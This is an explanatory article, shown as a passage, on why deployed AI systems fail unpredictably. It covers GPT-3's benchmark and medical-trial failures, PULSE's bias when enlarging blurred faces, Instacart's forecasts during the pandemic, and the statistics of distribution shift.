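# Unpredictable failure of deployed AI systems: a language model, a face-generating network and a supply-chain forecast

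## What it means for an AI system to fail unpredictably

An AI system fails unpredictably when it goes wrong on cases its users had good reason to think it would handle. This happens mostly in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee that its chance of failure is extremely low, but according to an AI safety overview by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), nobody can yet do the same for modern machine learning. People therefore judge these systems mostly by trying them out, and a system that did well in the trial can do badly later on work that looks much the same.

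Three cases from 2020 show how large the gap can be.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that readers could tell short news articles written by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, from human-written ones with only 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, reports that when staff at the health technology company Nabla tried the model on medical tasks, it missed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and encouraged suicide when a mock patient raised it.

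PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) recruited 40 raters, who gave the program's images 3.60 out of 5 and real high-resolution photographs 3.74. After an easy-to-run version went online, users put in a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man, as The Verge reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

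Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a model to forecast whether an item will be on the shelf when a shopper arrives. The company's metric for judging the model was 93% before the coronavirus pandemic. From mid-March 2020 it fell to 61%, as Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*.

All three systems were deployed, meaning people outside the teams that built them were using them. People used PULSE through a public demonstration.

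### How a model gets its behaviour from data

A learned model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for all the examples, which are called the training data. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of text in filtered web pages, books and English-language Wikipedia. Instacart's model was trained on records in which shoppers had marked items as found or not found. According to Instacart's engineering blog, it estimates the probability that a shopper will find each item in each store.

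The model's output for a particular medical question or box of eggs depends on the regularities that training left in its parameters, not on instructions written for that case. These regularities tend to work well when the training data included many similar cases. With few similar cases, the developers have much less reason to expect a good result, but the model will usually still produce an output.

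To measure the result of training, developers hold back some examples, called the test data, and count how many the model gets right. Accuracy is the share of correct answers across the whole test. The test data must be kept separate from the training data because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. This separation can be difficult to achieve. Brown and colleagues tried to remove from GPT-3's training text everything that overlapped with their benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), but a bug left some of the overlap in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead estimated the overlap's effect, found it minimal for most benchmarks, and withheld or marked the scores they thought it might have inflated.

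Even a clean test score is an average over a particular set of cases. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but only about one in ten five-digit additions, so its measured accuracy at arithmetic depends on how many long numbers the tester includes.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability, not reliability. They say a reliability claim must define failure, state the conditions of use, and rest on evidence gathered under those conditions. The claim no longer holds when the conditions materially change. The definition of failure is easy to overlook. PULSE's raters, for example, scored how good the pictures looked, so a good-looking picture of the wrong person would have received the top score.

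### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People use the word for at least four different things. They're worth separating because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

**The result varies between identical runs.** A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a high temperature, Riera and colleagues got two contradictory answers from GPT-3 to the same input. At a temperature of zero they got the same answer every time, though this doesn't make the answer correct.

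An accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) fails predictably on certain tasks or fails at random, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Suppose two agents each score 80%. One always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, so its users can learn to do those themselves. The other fails on any task one time in five, so its chance of getting a given task right three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Variation isn't always a fault, though. PULSE starts its search from a random point and can return several different faces for one blurred picture. Menon and colleagues present this as an advantage, since many faces do fit the same few pixels.

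**The result changes with small changes of input.** GPT-3 is mainly unpredictable in this sense. Nabla's staff found that wording the same question in two ways could produce very different answers, and a patient can't know which wording will get the better one. Much stronger models still have some of this weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average was 85.8%. That figure combines run-to-run variation with sensitivity to the prompt, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

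A model's output can get worse as the world changes, even if the model stays the same. Instacart's forecasts worsened because they relied on weeks of records from a time when customers bought toilet paper only occasionally. The decline can also be slow. In 2008, Google built a model that estimated the spread of flu from search queries. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET attributes such failures to signals that stop being reliable, and adds that machine-learning systems are poor at detecting when this happens.

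**Users cannot tell which cases will fail.** PULSE is the main example. When its search succeeds, it produces a sharp, plausible face that matches the user's low-resolution image when scaled down, whether or not it resembles the person in the photograph. People noticed the error with Obama's photograph because they knew what he looks like, but they would have had no way to check a stranger's.

GPT-3's prose had the same defect. It often gave wrong answers in good grammar, and Riera and colleagues worried that a tired doctor in an emergency department could mistake one for sound advice. A later review of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, suggests that fluency is still a poor guide to accuracy. In The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, a physician gave four of twelve answers full marks and four a failing grade. He complained that the bad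 answers sounded as confident as the good ones, and doubted that a layperson could tell them apart. The sample was small, with twelve answers and one grader.

Inability to foresee failures is arguably the most serious of the four in practice, because users cannot tell which outputs to check. A system that is often wrong can still be useful if it signals when it is likely to be wrong, since someone can check those cases. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for how well failures can be foreseen, and treat consistency across runs and tolerance of changed inputs as separate parts of reliability.

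### When the mix of cases changes

The distribution of cases is how often a system encounters each kind of case. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training or testing and the distribution in use. It can make a model that scored well score much worse, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Imagine a model that reads parcel labels and sends each parcel to a depot. It is right on 98% of printed labels, which are common, and on 60% of handwritten ones, which are rare. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each kind of label, weighted by how often that kind turns up. If 2% of the parcels in the test have handwritten labels, the result is

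0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 60% = 97.2%.

Now the firm takes on a contract with small rural senders, and 70% of the labels are handwritten:

0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 60% = 71.4%.

The model has not changed, and its accuracy on each kind of label is the same as before. Overall accuracy falls by 3.8 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the percentage of labels that are handwritten.

The model was already weak on handwritten labels when it was tested. Among 1,000 test parcels, 20 would have had handwritten labels, and the model would have misrouted about 8 of them. But those 8 were among about 28 errors in total, and a manager looking at 97.2% accuracy had no particular reason to go through them. The model's accuracy for people who write their labels by hand was 60% from the first day, so the rural contract did not create the bad service they received. Before the contract, there were too few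 of them to lower the average much.

A different kind of change affects the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the depots redraw their districts. The labels look the same and arrive in the same proportions, but a label that used to mean the northern depot now means the eastern one. Accuracy on printed labels might drop from 98% to 80%, and reweighting the old test scores would not reveal the drop.

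Both changes are forms of what statisticians call dataset shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint probability P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct outcome. This probability is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely each outcome is given that input. When only P(X) changes, as with the rural contract, the shift is called covariate shift. When P(Y|X) changes, as with the redrawn districts, many writers call it concept drift. In a third kind, prior probability shift, some outcomes become more frequent while the cases belonging to each outcome look as they did before.

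Card fraud illustrates the distinction. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, gives seasonal shopping as an example of covariate shift: customers buy different things in December, but thieves' methods stay the same. If thieves start to imitate ordinary shoppers, the same pattern of purchases carries a different risk of fraud, which is concept drift. According to the survey, fraud researchers discuss concept drift more than any other type of shift.

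An operator's options depend on which kind of change has occurred. After a pure change of mix, an operator who has separate scores for each kind of case and knows the new proportions can calculate the new accuracy, provided that the cases within each kind are still much the same. For prior probability shift, the operator can use Bayes' theorem to correct the model's probabilities once the new frequencies are known. *Shift Happens* calls concept drift hard to adapt to in general, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed in an unknown way, and the operator has to collect new outcomes to find out how. Instacart probably faced both a change of mix and concept drift in March 2020. Customers ordered a different basket of goods, and items that had been reliably in stock for a long time were suddenly missing from the shelf.

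### Robustness, specification and assurance

The four meanings of "unpredictable" describe what a user sees. A common scheme in AI safety sorts failures by where the fault lies. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for CSET, take it over from the safety team at the AI company DeepMind:

- **Robustness** fails when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. Distribution shift belongs here.
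- **Specification** fails when the goal that the designers gave the system differs subtly from what they wanted.
- **Assurance** fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

Arnold and Toner illustrate each kind of failure with fictional accidents. A skin-cancer app trained and tested mainly on northern European data misses cancers on dark skin. Factory software told to minimise outages on the packaging line wrecks the machines that supply it, so the line never starts. Ambulance dispatchers see a routing program send patients to a few overloaded hospitals but don't intervene, because its odd decisions have always worked out before. The brief calls these scenarios plausible and bases most of them on real incidents.

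The real failures of GPT-3, PULSE and Instacart's model fit the three categories less neatly than the invented ones. Instacart's is the closest to a pure robustness failure, and assurance worked reasonably well there, since the falling metric alerted the engineers. GPT-3's medical errors look more like a specification problem, because training rewarded likely text rather than the true text a doctor needs. PULSE fits all three categories. Menon and colleagues noticed the bias on photographs from outside their test set, which suggests a robustness problem. The program's goal was a realistic face that shrinks to the given pixels, and a white man's face fully met that goal, which suggests a specification problem. By The Verge's account, the researchers had not noticed the bias before the tool became widely accessible, which is a lapse of assurance if the term is stretched to cover checks before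 release. The categories are therefore more useful for asking what went wrong than for classifying failures.

Assurance is also where rare cases cause the most trouble, because companies often check a model by having people review a small sample of its decisions. Arnold and Toner argue that such a sample may show acceptable behaviour on average but cannot give confidence about extreme cases. With the parcel model, for example, where 2% of labels are handwritten, an inspector who pulls 50 parcels at random will find one handwritten label on average, and more than a third of the time will find none.

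## Case report: the language model GPT-3

GPT-3 accepts any text and responds with more text, so nobody could list in advance the kinds of input it would receive. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described the model in May 2020, and the company let selected outsiders use it over the internet from June. These users soon had it write poems, build web pages and answer medical questions. Brown and colleagues had tested it on more than two dozen language datasets and some tasks of their own, but these covered only a small part of what people later used it for.

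GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, but it is still worth studying because its developers, critics and admirers all published what they tried, and they disagreed about what the failures meant.

### How GPT-3 produces text

GPT-3 handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token is to come next. A separate step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces all of GPT-3's output, including stories and diagnoses.

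Training pushed the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text, whether or not the text was true. The penalty at each token was −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given to the token that followed. The penalty was 0.69 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%.

Picking the next token is called sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives Canberra a probability of 50%, Sydney 40% and Melbourne 10%. The temperature setting, T, replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes, and about four users in ten get Sydney. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 60%, 38% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so practically every user gets Canberra. If training had made Sydney slightly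 more likely than Canberra, they would all get Sydney instead.

Two other settings affect the tests below. Top-p drops unlikely tokens before the draw. At 0.9, it keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, which would remove Melbourne here. A frequency penalty discourages repetition by making tokens less likely the more often they have already appeared.

The fluency of GPT-3's text doesn't indicate whether the text is true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is as fluent as the correct sentence, which names Canberra. Almost every sentence in the training data gives the model practice at grammar, but only a few give it practice at any particular fact. When a fact is rare or missing in the data, the model can still finish the sentence fluently. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective weights every token equally and has no notion of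 which tokens are most important to predict.

The probabilities behind the text contain some information about uncertainty. In the example, a 50–40 split would be a warning, but someone who reads only the finished sentence never sees it. Even a user who saw the probabilities could not simply trust them. Brown and colleagues warn that GPT-3 is not necessarily well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, so answers it gives a probability of 80% may not be right 80% of the time.

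People direct the model through the prompt, the text they supply for it to continue. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples of each new task. With GPT-3, a user could put a handful of solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the most likely continuation was often the solution. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning, although the examples don't change the model's parameters, only what text is likely to come next. The method made GPT-3 very flexible, but it also made each user's wording and examples part of the system, so the system varied from user to user.

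### What OpenAI measured

Some of GPT-3's few-shot results were remarkable for 2020. It scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, 18 points above the previous best. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2% without looking anything up. Other results were poor. It scored 49.4%, no better than chance, at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

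The news-article experiment drew the most attention. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, after showing it three other news articles as examples. A program selected the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones. Around 80 American participants judged whether a person or a machine had written each article, and they were right 52% of the time. As a control, other participants judged articles from a small, deliberately bad model and were right 86% of the time, so people could recognize machine writing when its flaws were noticeable. With articles of about 500 words, accuracy on GPT-3's articles was still about 52%.

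GPT-3 had no access to the events in the headlines, so it had to make up whatever the headline and subtitle did not supply, and readers mostly could not tell. Brown and colleagues note that factual errors can reveal that an article is machine-written, but only a reader who knows the facts can notice them. The experiment is often cited as a measure of how well GPT-3 wrote, but it is also fairly direct evidence that people cannot judge by style whether such text is accurate.

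Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 randomly generated arithmetic problems of each type. They put solved problems in the prompt and counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly right.

| Problem | Share exactly right |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 99% |
| Three-digit addition | 80% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
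| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29% |

Memorised sums can't explain GPT-3's good arithmetic scores, because when the researchers searched the training data for the three-digit problems, they found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was doing some version of the calculation.

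A person who can add three-digit numbers can also add five-digit ones, though more slowly, because the procedure is the same. A user who tried GPT-3 on a few short sums and assumed the same of it would have expected it to succeed on five-digit sums, but it failed nine times in ten. People are also less likely to check long sums in their heads.

Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 contradicted itself in long passages and sometimes produced sentences unrelated to the rest. It had particular difficulty with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

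### Marcus and Davis go looking for failures

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis examined that last weakness in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. Marcus is an AI entrepreneur and emeritus professor at New York University, where Davis is a computer scientist. They argued that GPT-3 learns how words go with other words but nothing about the world, so nobody can trust its output, and they gave six examples.

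In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his bathing suit is clean and stylish. GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff showed him in. In a third, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 continued the story for one more clause, then turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

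*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full record of the 157 tests behind the article. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. Marcus and Davis wrote prompts that they expected to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded the prompts that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many. They graded the results as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They were right, because a 45% failure rate on prompts that had already failed on a related system cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on ordinary ones.

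Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9 and a frequency penalty. Two of the six prompts that failed in the magazine article had succeeded at the other setting. At temperature zero, the cigarette butt sensibly got stuck in the lemonade glass, and the cremation association appeared only at 0.7. When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw at temperature zero and taking the table apart at 0.7, so a user couldn't have avoided both failures by sticking to one setting.

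In one case, GPT-3 gave a wrong answer because Marcus and Davis had left a blank space, invisible on a screen, at the end of the prompt. The prompt said that 38 of 60 potential jurors had been released and asked GPT-3 to continue from "resulting in a jury of". GPT-3 wrote "twelve" and then continued with muddled numbers. Without the space, it gave the correct figure, 22. The space mattered because the software divides text into tokens, and a space normally belongs to the same token as the word after it. A prompt that ends in a bare space is therefore unlike most of the training text.

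The cranberry story also casts doubt on some of the successes. Marcus and Davis replaced the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in turn. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital in each version, and they marked all three as successes. GPT-3 therefore predicted harm from all four drinks, with a worse outcome for grape juice than for bleach. It was most likely continuing a familiar kind of story, in which someone who can't smell a drink is about to be poisoned. If so, its correct answer about bleach had little to do with bleach, and a tester who tried only bleach would have been falsely reassured.

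One problem with the tests is that the prompts opened odd stories for GPT-3 to continue and didn't ask for facts or advice. A human writer might well have continued the grape-juice story in the same way, since stories seldom mention a bad cold for no reason. Some of the grades are also debatable. When a prompt described a diner trying to drink soup with his eyeglasses, GPT-3 had him borrow a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

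### Nabla's medical trial

Nabla's staff wanted to know whether GPT-3 could do work that a health company might pay for. They published their results in October 2020. Staff played the patients in the trial, so no real patient was relying on the answers. OpenAI's guidelines already classed healthcare as high-stakes and diagnosis as an unsupported use. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, has since downgraded the case from an incident to an "issue" because it doesn't meet its current criteria for an incident.

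Riera and colleagues tested GPT-3 on six tasks, roughly in order of medical risk, starting with booking appointments. The model seemed to manage at first, but after a few messages it offered 7 p.m. to a patient who had set a 6 p.m. limit at the start.

The testers next gave GPT-3 an insurance task. They put a four-page table of benefits into the prompt, which listed a patient's charge as $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI scan. GPT-3 found the charge for the X-ray but couldn't add up the cost of several examinations. It had got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's tests, but those prompts contained solved sums followed by a new one. In the insurance task, it had to find the numbers in a long document and work out that the question called for addition.

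The third task was mental health support, which Riera and colleagues thought was probably one of the best uses for GPT-3 in healthcare. In one conversation it suggested recycling as a way to reduce stress, and they found its reasoning convoluted but quite sensible. In another, a mock patient asked about suicide and GPT-3 told them to kill themselves, as The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) also reported. Riera and colleagues compared this with Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist using fixed rules. Eliza understood nothing, but its designers controlled everything it could say and so could rule out a harmful reply in advance, which was impossible with GPT-3. Nobody could have foreseen the dangerous conversation from the friendly ones, because the same process produced them all.

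In the fourth task, summarising medical documents, GPT-3 oversimplified dangerously and had trouble connecting causes with consequences. In the fifth, answering medical questions, it got one of the two published examples right and the other wrong, and gave no references that a doctor could check.

The testers tried diagnosis last. When they entered a little girl's symptoms, GPT-3 failed to account for her fever, which pointed to an infection of the sinuses near the eyes, and its answer included a rash that she didn't have. When they described the symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, its answer was to do some stretches, according to the news item *GPT-3 Is No MD*. Riera and colleagues preferred existing symptom checkers, partly because these list several possible conditions with a probability for each, so a doctor can see when the result is uncertain.

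The testers also noticed that GPT-3 seemed warmer and more empathetic with the repetition penalties switched on, and cold and repetitive without them. A developer could therefore make the model sound more trustworthy with a setting that does not make its medical advice more accurate.

In their trial, Riera and colleagues showed one or two conversations for each task and gave no error rates, so we can't tell how often GPT-3 would have failed. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) reported that Yann LeCun had also called GPT-3 weak at dialogue and answering questions, but his support was less independent than it looked, because Riera and colleagues thank him for reading drafts of their article. The missing error rates matter less for the safety question, because one reply that encourages suicide is enough to show that the model can produce one,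 and Nabla's staff found such a reply in a small trial.

### What a failed prompt proves

Marcus and Davis expected critics to say that a better prompt would have worked, and they had found one themselves. When they rewrote the cranberry story as a question with two options, a dangerous mixture or a safe one, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one. This is weak evidence of understanding, since a random guess would be right half the time. But Marcus and Davis made a different argument, that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

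The best-known advocate of the better-prompt reply is Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3 in 2020. On this view, a bad output can't prove that the model lacks an ability, though a good one can prove that it has it. The tester may have written a prompt that looks like the start of a joke, or given too few examples. Random sampling may also have produced a wrong answer where the model would usually give a right one. What matters is therefore whether any prompt works. Another early user reached the same conclusion in *GPT-3*, a post on writing fiction with the model, after comparing story openings from four slightly different prompts.

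Good evidence supports this reply. Branwen noted that better prompts brought the score above 70% on the word-meaning test where OpenAI's prompt had scored no better than chance. The model's arithmetic improved greatly when users wrote long numbers with commas, which changes how the software divides them into tokens. The model's parameters had not changed, so it must have had the ability all along, and OpenAI had underestimated it.

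The reply is sound as a claim about ability, but it needs a safeguard. "GPT-3 can do this" means that at least one prompt gets it done, and with enough prompts, one is likely to succeed by chance. If GPT-3 answered a yes-or-no question at random, the chance that at least one of five prompts would give the right answer is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A tester therefore has to keep the successful prompt unchanged and try it on new questions. The word-meaning result is convincing because it covers a whole benchmark, whereas the reworded cranberry question covers only one drink.

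Unlike a tester, a user with chest pain types one question in her own words. She could try five wordings, but she couldn't recognise the best answer without already knowing what was wrong with her. She needs a model that is usually right across the wordings that people like her use. If a model were right 95% of the time with an expert's prompt and 60% of the time with hers, the 95% would be a fair measure of what the model can do, but it wouldn't help her.

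Developers can close part of this gap by finding a good prompt once and putting it in front of every user's question. Davis tested such a prompt. GPT-3 tended to answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, but an early user had found that it would reject them if the prompt told it to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. Davis extended that prompt with three examples and the option of answering "I don't know", and reported every question he tried. With the new prompt, GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

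Part of this apparently failed repair worked. Davis reran some of the questions with the original prompt, which didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer, and those that had previously received that reply now received wrong answers. The option had therefore replaced wrong answers with "I don't know", which is what a user would want, while the instruction about nonsense did some harm. A developer who added both together without testing them on ordinary questions would not have known which one helped and which did harm.

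A user who doesn't know the right answer can also get more out of the model by sampling several complete answers and keeping the one to which the model gives the highest overall probability. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature zero a prompt can return the same wrong answer every time, even though sampling and ranking would almost always find the right one, and said that this had happened with some of the published failures. The method can find a right answer that has a high overall probability but that the model misses when it picks one token at a time. It can't help where the model gives a false answer the highest probability, as with Sydney in the earlier example.

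The reply that GPT-3 can succeed with a better prompt seriously weakens the claim that it had no grasp of anything beyond word patterns. It hardly weakens the claim that people shouldn't rely on GPT-3. If anything, it supports that claim, because users have to worry about commas and blank spaces when such details determine whether an ability appears.

### Which failures later models overcame

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six prompts from the magazine article to an updated GPT-3, which got four right, one questionable and one wrong. This result may overstate the model's progress, because the 2020 model had already got two of those four right, the lemonade and dining table prompts, at its other setting. Prompts chosen because they failed once will tend to do better on a second try, even if the model hasn't changed.

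Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole collection as 80 tests at a single setting. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50% against 45% in 2020. With so few tests, a difference of five points could easily be chance. However, they found that the new version rarely drifted into nonsense, varied less from run to run, and made subtler mistakes. Its answer to rain-soaked flour was now to replace it, whereas the old version's was to dry it out.

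In 2022 GPT-3 got some problems wrong that it had solved in 2020. For example, given six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three more join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but said five in 2022. Davis and Marcus point out that developers improve a model's average score, but nothing in the process guarantees that a new version will still solve every problem the previous one did. A company that has checked a model on its own tasks therefore cannot assume that the results still hold after an update, even when the new version is better overall.

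High single-try scores on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that by 2026 the best models had stopped making most of the everyday blunders. Judging by the physician's review of ChatGPT in The Washington Post, answers that sound right but are wrong seem to have been harder to eliminate. They are also harder for readers to catch, since spotting one wrong detail in an otherwise sensible page of medical advice takes much more expertise than seeing that a bathing suit is wrong for court.

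## Case report: PULSE, a neural network that invents detail in blurred faces

Menon and colleagues presented PULSE in June 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and that same month it became one of the best-known examples of racial bias in AI. The program adds details that the blurred picture doesn't contain, so nobody can check its faces the way a doctor can check a wrong answer from GPT-3 against a textbook.

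### How a face generator learns

PULSE gets its faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that developers train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph from the training data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, wrote the goal of training as one formula:

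min_G max_D E_x[ln D(x)] + E_z[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means the average over real photographs x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The computer adjusts the discriminator to raise the total, so that it scores photographs near 1 and generated images near 0. It then adjusts the generator to lower the total, so that its images score higher, and keeps alternating between the two. If photographs score 0.9 and generated images 0.1, the total is about −0.21. If the generated images become so good that the discriminator scores everything 0.5, the total is about −1.39, the lowest any generator can reach against the best possible discriminator.

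The generator affects only the second term, which depends only on the images it produces, so it isn't directly penalized for leaving out a kind of face. GPT-3's training penalty, by contrast, covered every token in the training text. In theory the discriminator corrects an omission, because when the generator produces too many faces of other kinds, images of those kinds are more likely to be generated and the discriminator gives them lower scores. In practice this often fails, and the generator ends up producing only part of the variety in its training data, a problem called mode collapse.

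The GAN inside PULSE is StyleGAN, which researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA built in 2018. They trained it on 70,000 photographs of faces from the website Flickr, using a variant of the formula above. Its generator takes 512 random numbers and produces a face of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Menon and colleagues used StyleGAN without training it further.

### How PULSE searches for a face

Most earlier programs for enlarging faces learned from pairs of small and large pictures, and training pushed them to get each pixel as close as possible to the original. Menon and colleagues show why this leads to blur. When many sharp pictures fit the same small one, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of them all, and the average of many different sets of eyelashes is a smear. Their program looks for a single sharp face instead:

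1. It picks a random z, and StyleGAN produces the face for it.
2. It shrinks this face to the size of the blurred picture.
3. It measures the difference between the two small pictures, pixel by pixel.
4. It calculates which small change to z would reduce the difference, and makes that change.
5. It repeats the last three steps with the new face, for 100 rounds in all, which takes about five seconds.

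In symbols, PULSE looks for a z such that

‖DS(G(z)) − I_LR‖ₚᵖ ≤ ε, with ‖z‖ = √d.

I_LR is the blurred picture, DS is the shrinking operation, and the left-hand side adds up the pixel differences, each raised to the power p. The tolerance ε was 0.001 in the paper's tests. The second condition keeps z on the surface of a sphere whose radius is the square root of d, the number of values in z.

The sphere is meant to keep the faces realistic. StyleGAN produces good faces from inputs like those used in its training, which were random lists of 512 numbers. Most such lists are very similar in length. If each number comes from a standard bell curve, the squared length averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so about 95% of the lists have a length between 21.2 and 24. The most probable point is the origin, where every number is zero, but almost no random list falls near it. An earlier method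 penalised improbable inputs, which pulled the search towards the origin and away from inputs like those used in training. Menon and colleagues fixed the length at √512, about 22.6, and let only the direction vary.

This strict version of the search worked badly because StyleGAN often could not produce a face that matched the blurred picture closely enough. The network uses its input 18 times, once in each layer, and normally all 18 copies are identical. PULSE lets the copies differ but penalizes the angles between them. Letting them differ more allows the search to match more pictures, but if they differ too much, the results are no longer faces. Other researchers had shown that a StyleGAN trained on faces can reproduce a picture of a cat if the 18 copies can differ without limit.

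### Why many faces fit one blurred picture

A 16 by 16 picture has 256 pixels and a 1024 by 1024 picture has 1,048,576, so each original pixel corresponds to a block of 64 by 64, or 4,096, new ones. Each pixel has three colour values, so the program has to produce more than three million numbers from the 768 in the blurred picture.

Each pixel in the blurred image gives little more than the average colour of a block in the original. A block that averages to mid-grey might be evenly grey, or half black and half white in any of a huge number of patterns. Similarly, a mid-brown average can come from brown skin in bright light or much paler skin in shadow, and the two can't be distinguished from that pixel alone. The artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that probably millions of faces reduce to the same pixel pattern, all of them equally "correct".

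Older methods had the same problem, but it was visible in their output. When they couldn't determine the eyelashes, they produced a smear. PULSE draws each lash sharply whether or not the input supports it, which removes the viewer's only sign of uncertainty.

PULSE can produce only realistic faces, which helps when the input is noisy. When Menon and colleagues added noise to the blurred pictures, it had little effect on the output, because StyleGAN doesn't generate noisy faces. But PULSE also produces a face when the picture shows something else. *Depixellation?*, on the blog AI Weirdness, reports that PULSE turned a pixelated toy giraffe into a human face, and that its results depended heavily on exactly where the face sat in the frame.

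### What the developers measured

Menon and colleagues tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers in this field commonly used. They compared it with two simple enlargement formulas, nearest neighbour (which repeats each pixel as a block) and bicubic (which blends neighbouring pixels), and with two neural networks, FSRNet and FSRGAN. The 40 raters scored 240 images from 1 to 5. An appendix gives PSNR, a standard measure of how closely an image's pixels match the original photograph. Higher values are better in both columns.

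| Method | Raters' score | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.01 | 21.78 |
| Bicubic | 1.34 | 23.40 |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 |
| Original photograph | 3.74 | – |

PULSE ranked first for looks and second to last for agreement with the original. Its PSNR was 3.9 decibels lower than FSRNet's, and because PSNR is logarithmic, that means its squared pixel error was roughly two and a half times as large. Menon and colleagues reply that they never aimed for pixel agreement, so the figures have no meaningful implications for their work. That's partly fair, since PSNR rewards blur, but the paper reports no test of whether the output still looks like the same person.

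The raters saw only images of 128 by 128 pixels, because the rival networks couldn't produce larger ones. At 1024 by 1024, the paper relies on NIQE, an automatic measure of naturalness in which lower is better. PULSE's invented faces scored 2.47 and the real photographs 3.90, so a good NIQE score doesn't show that a face is accurate.

### June 2020

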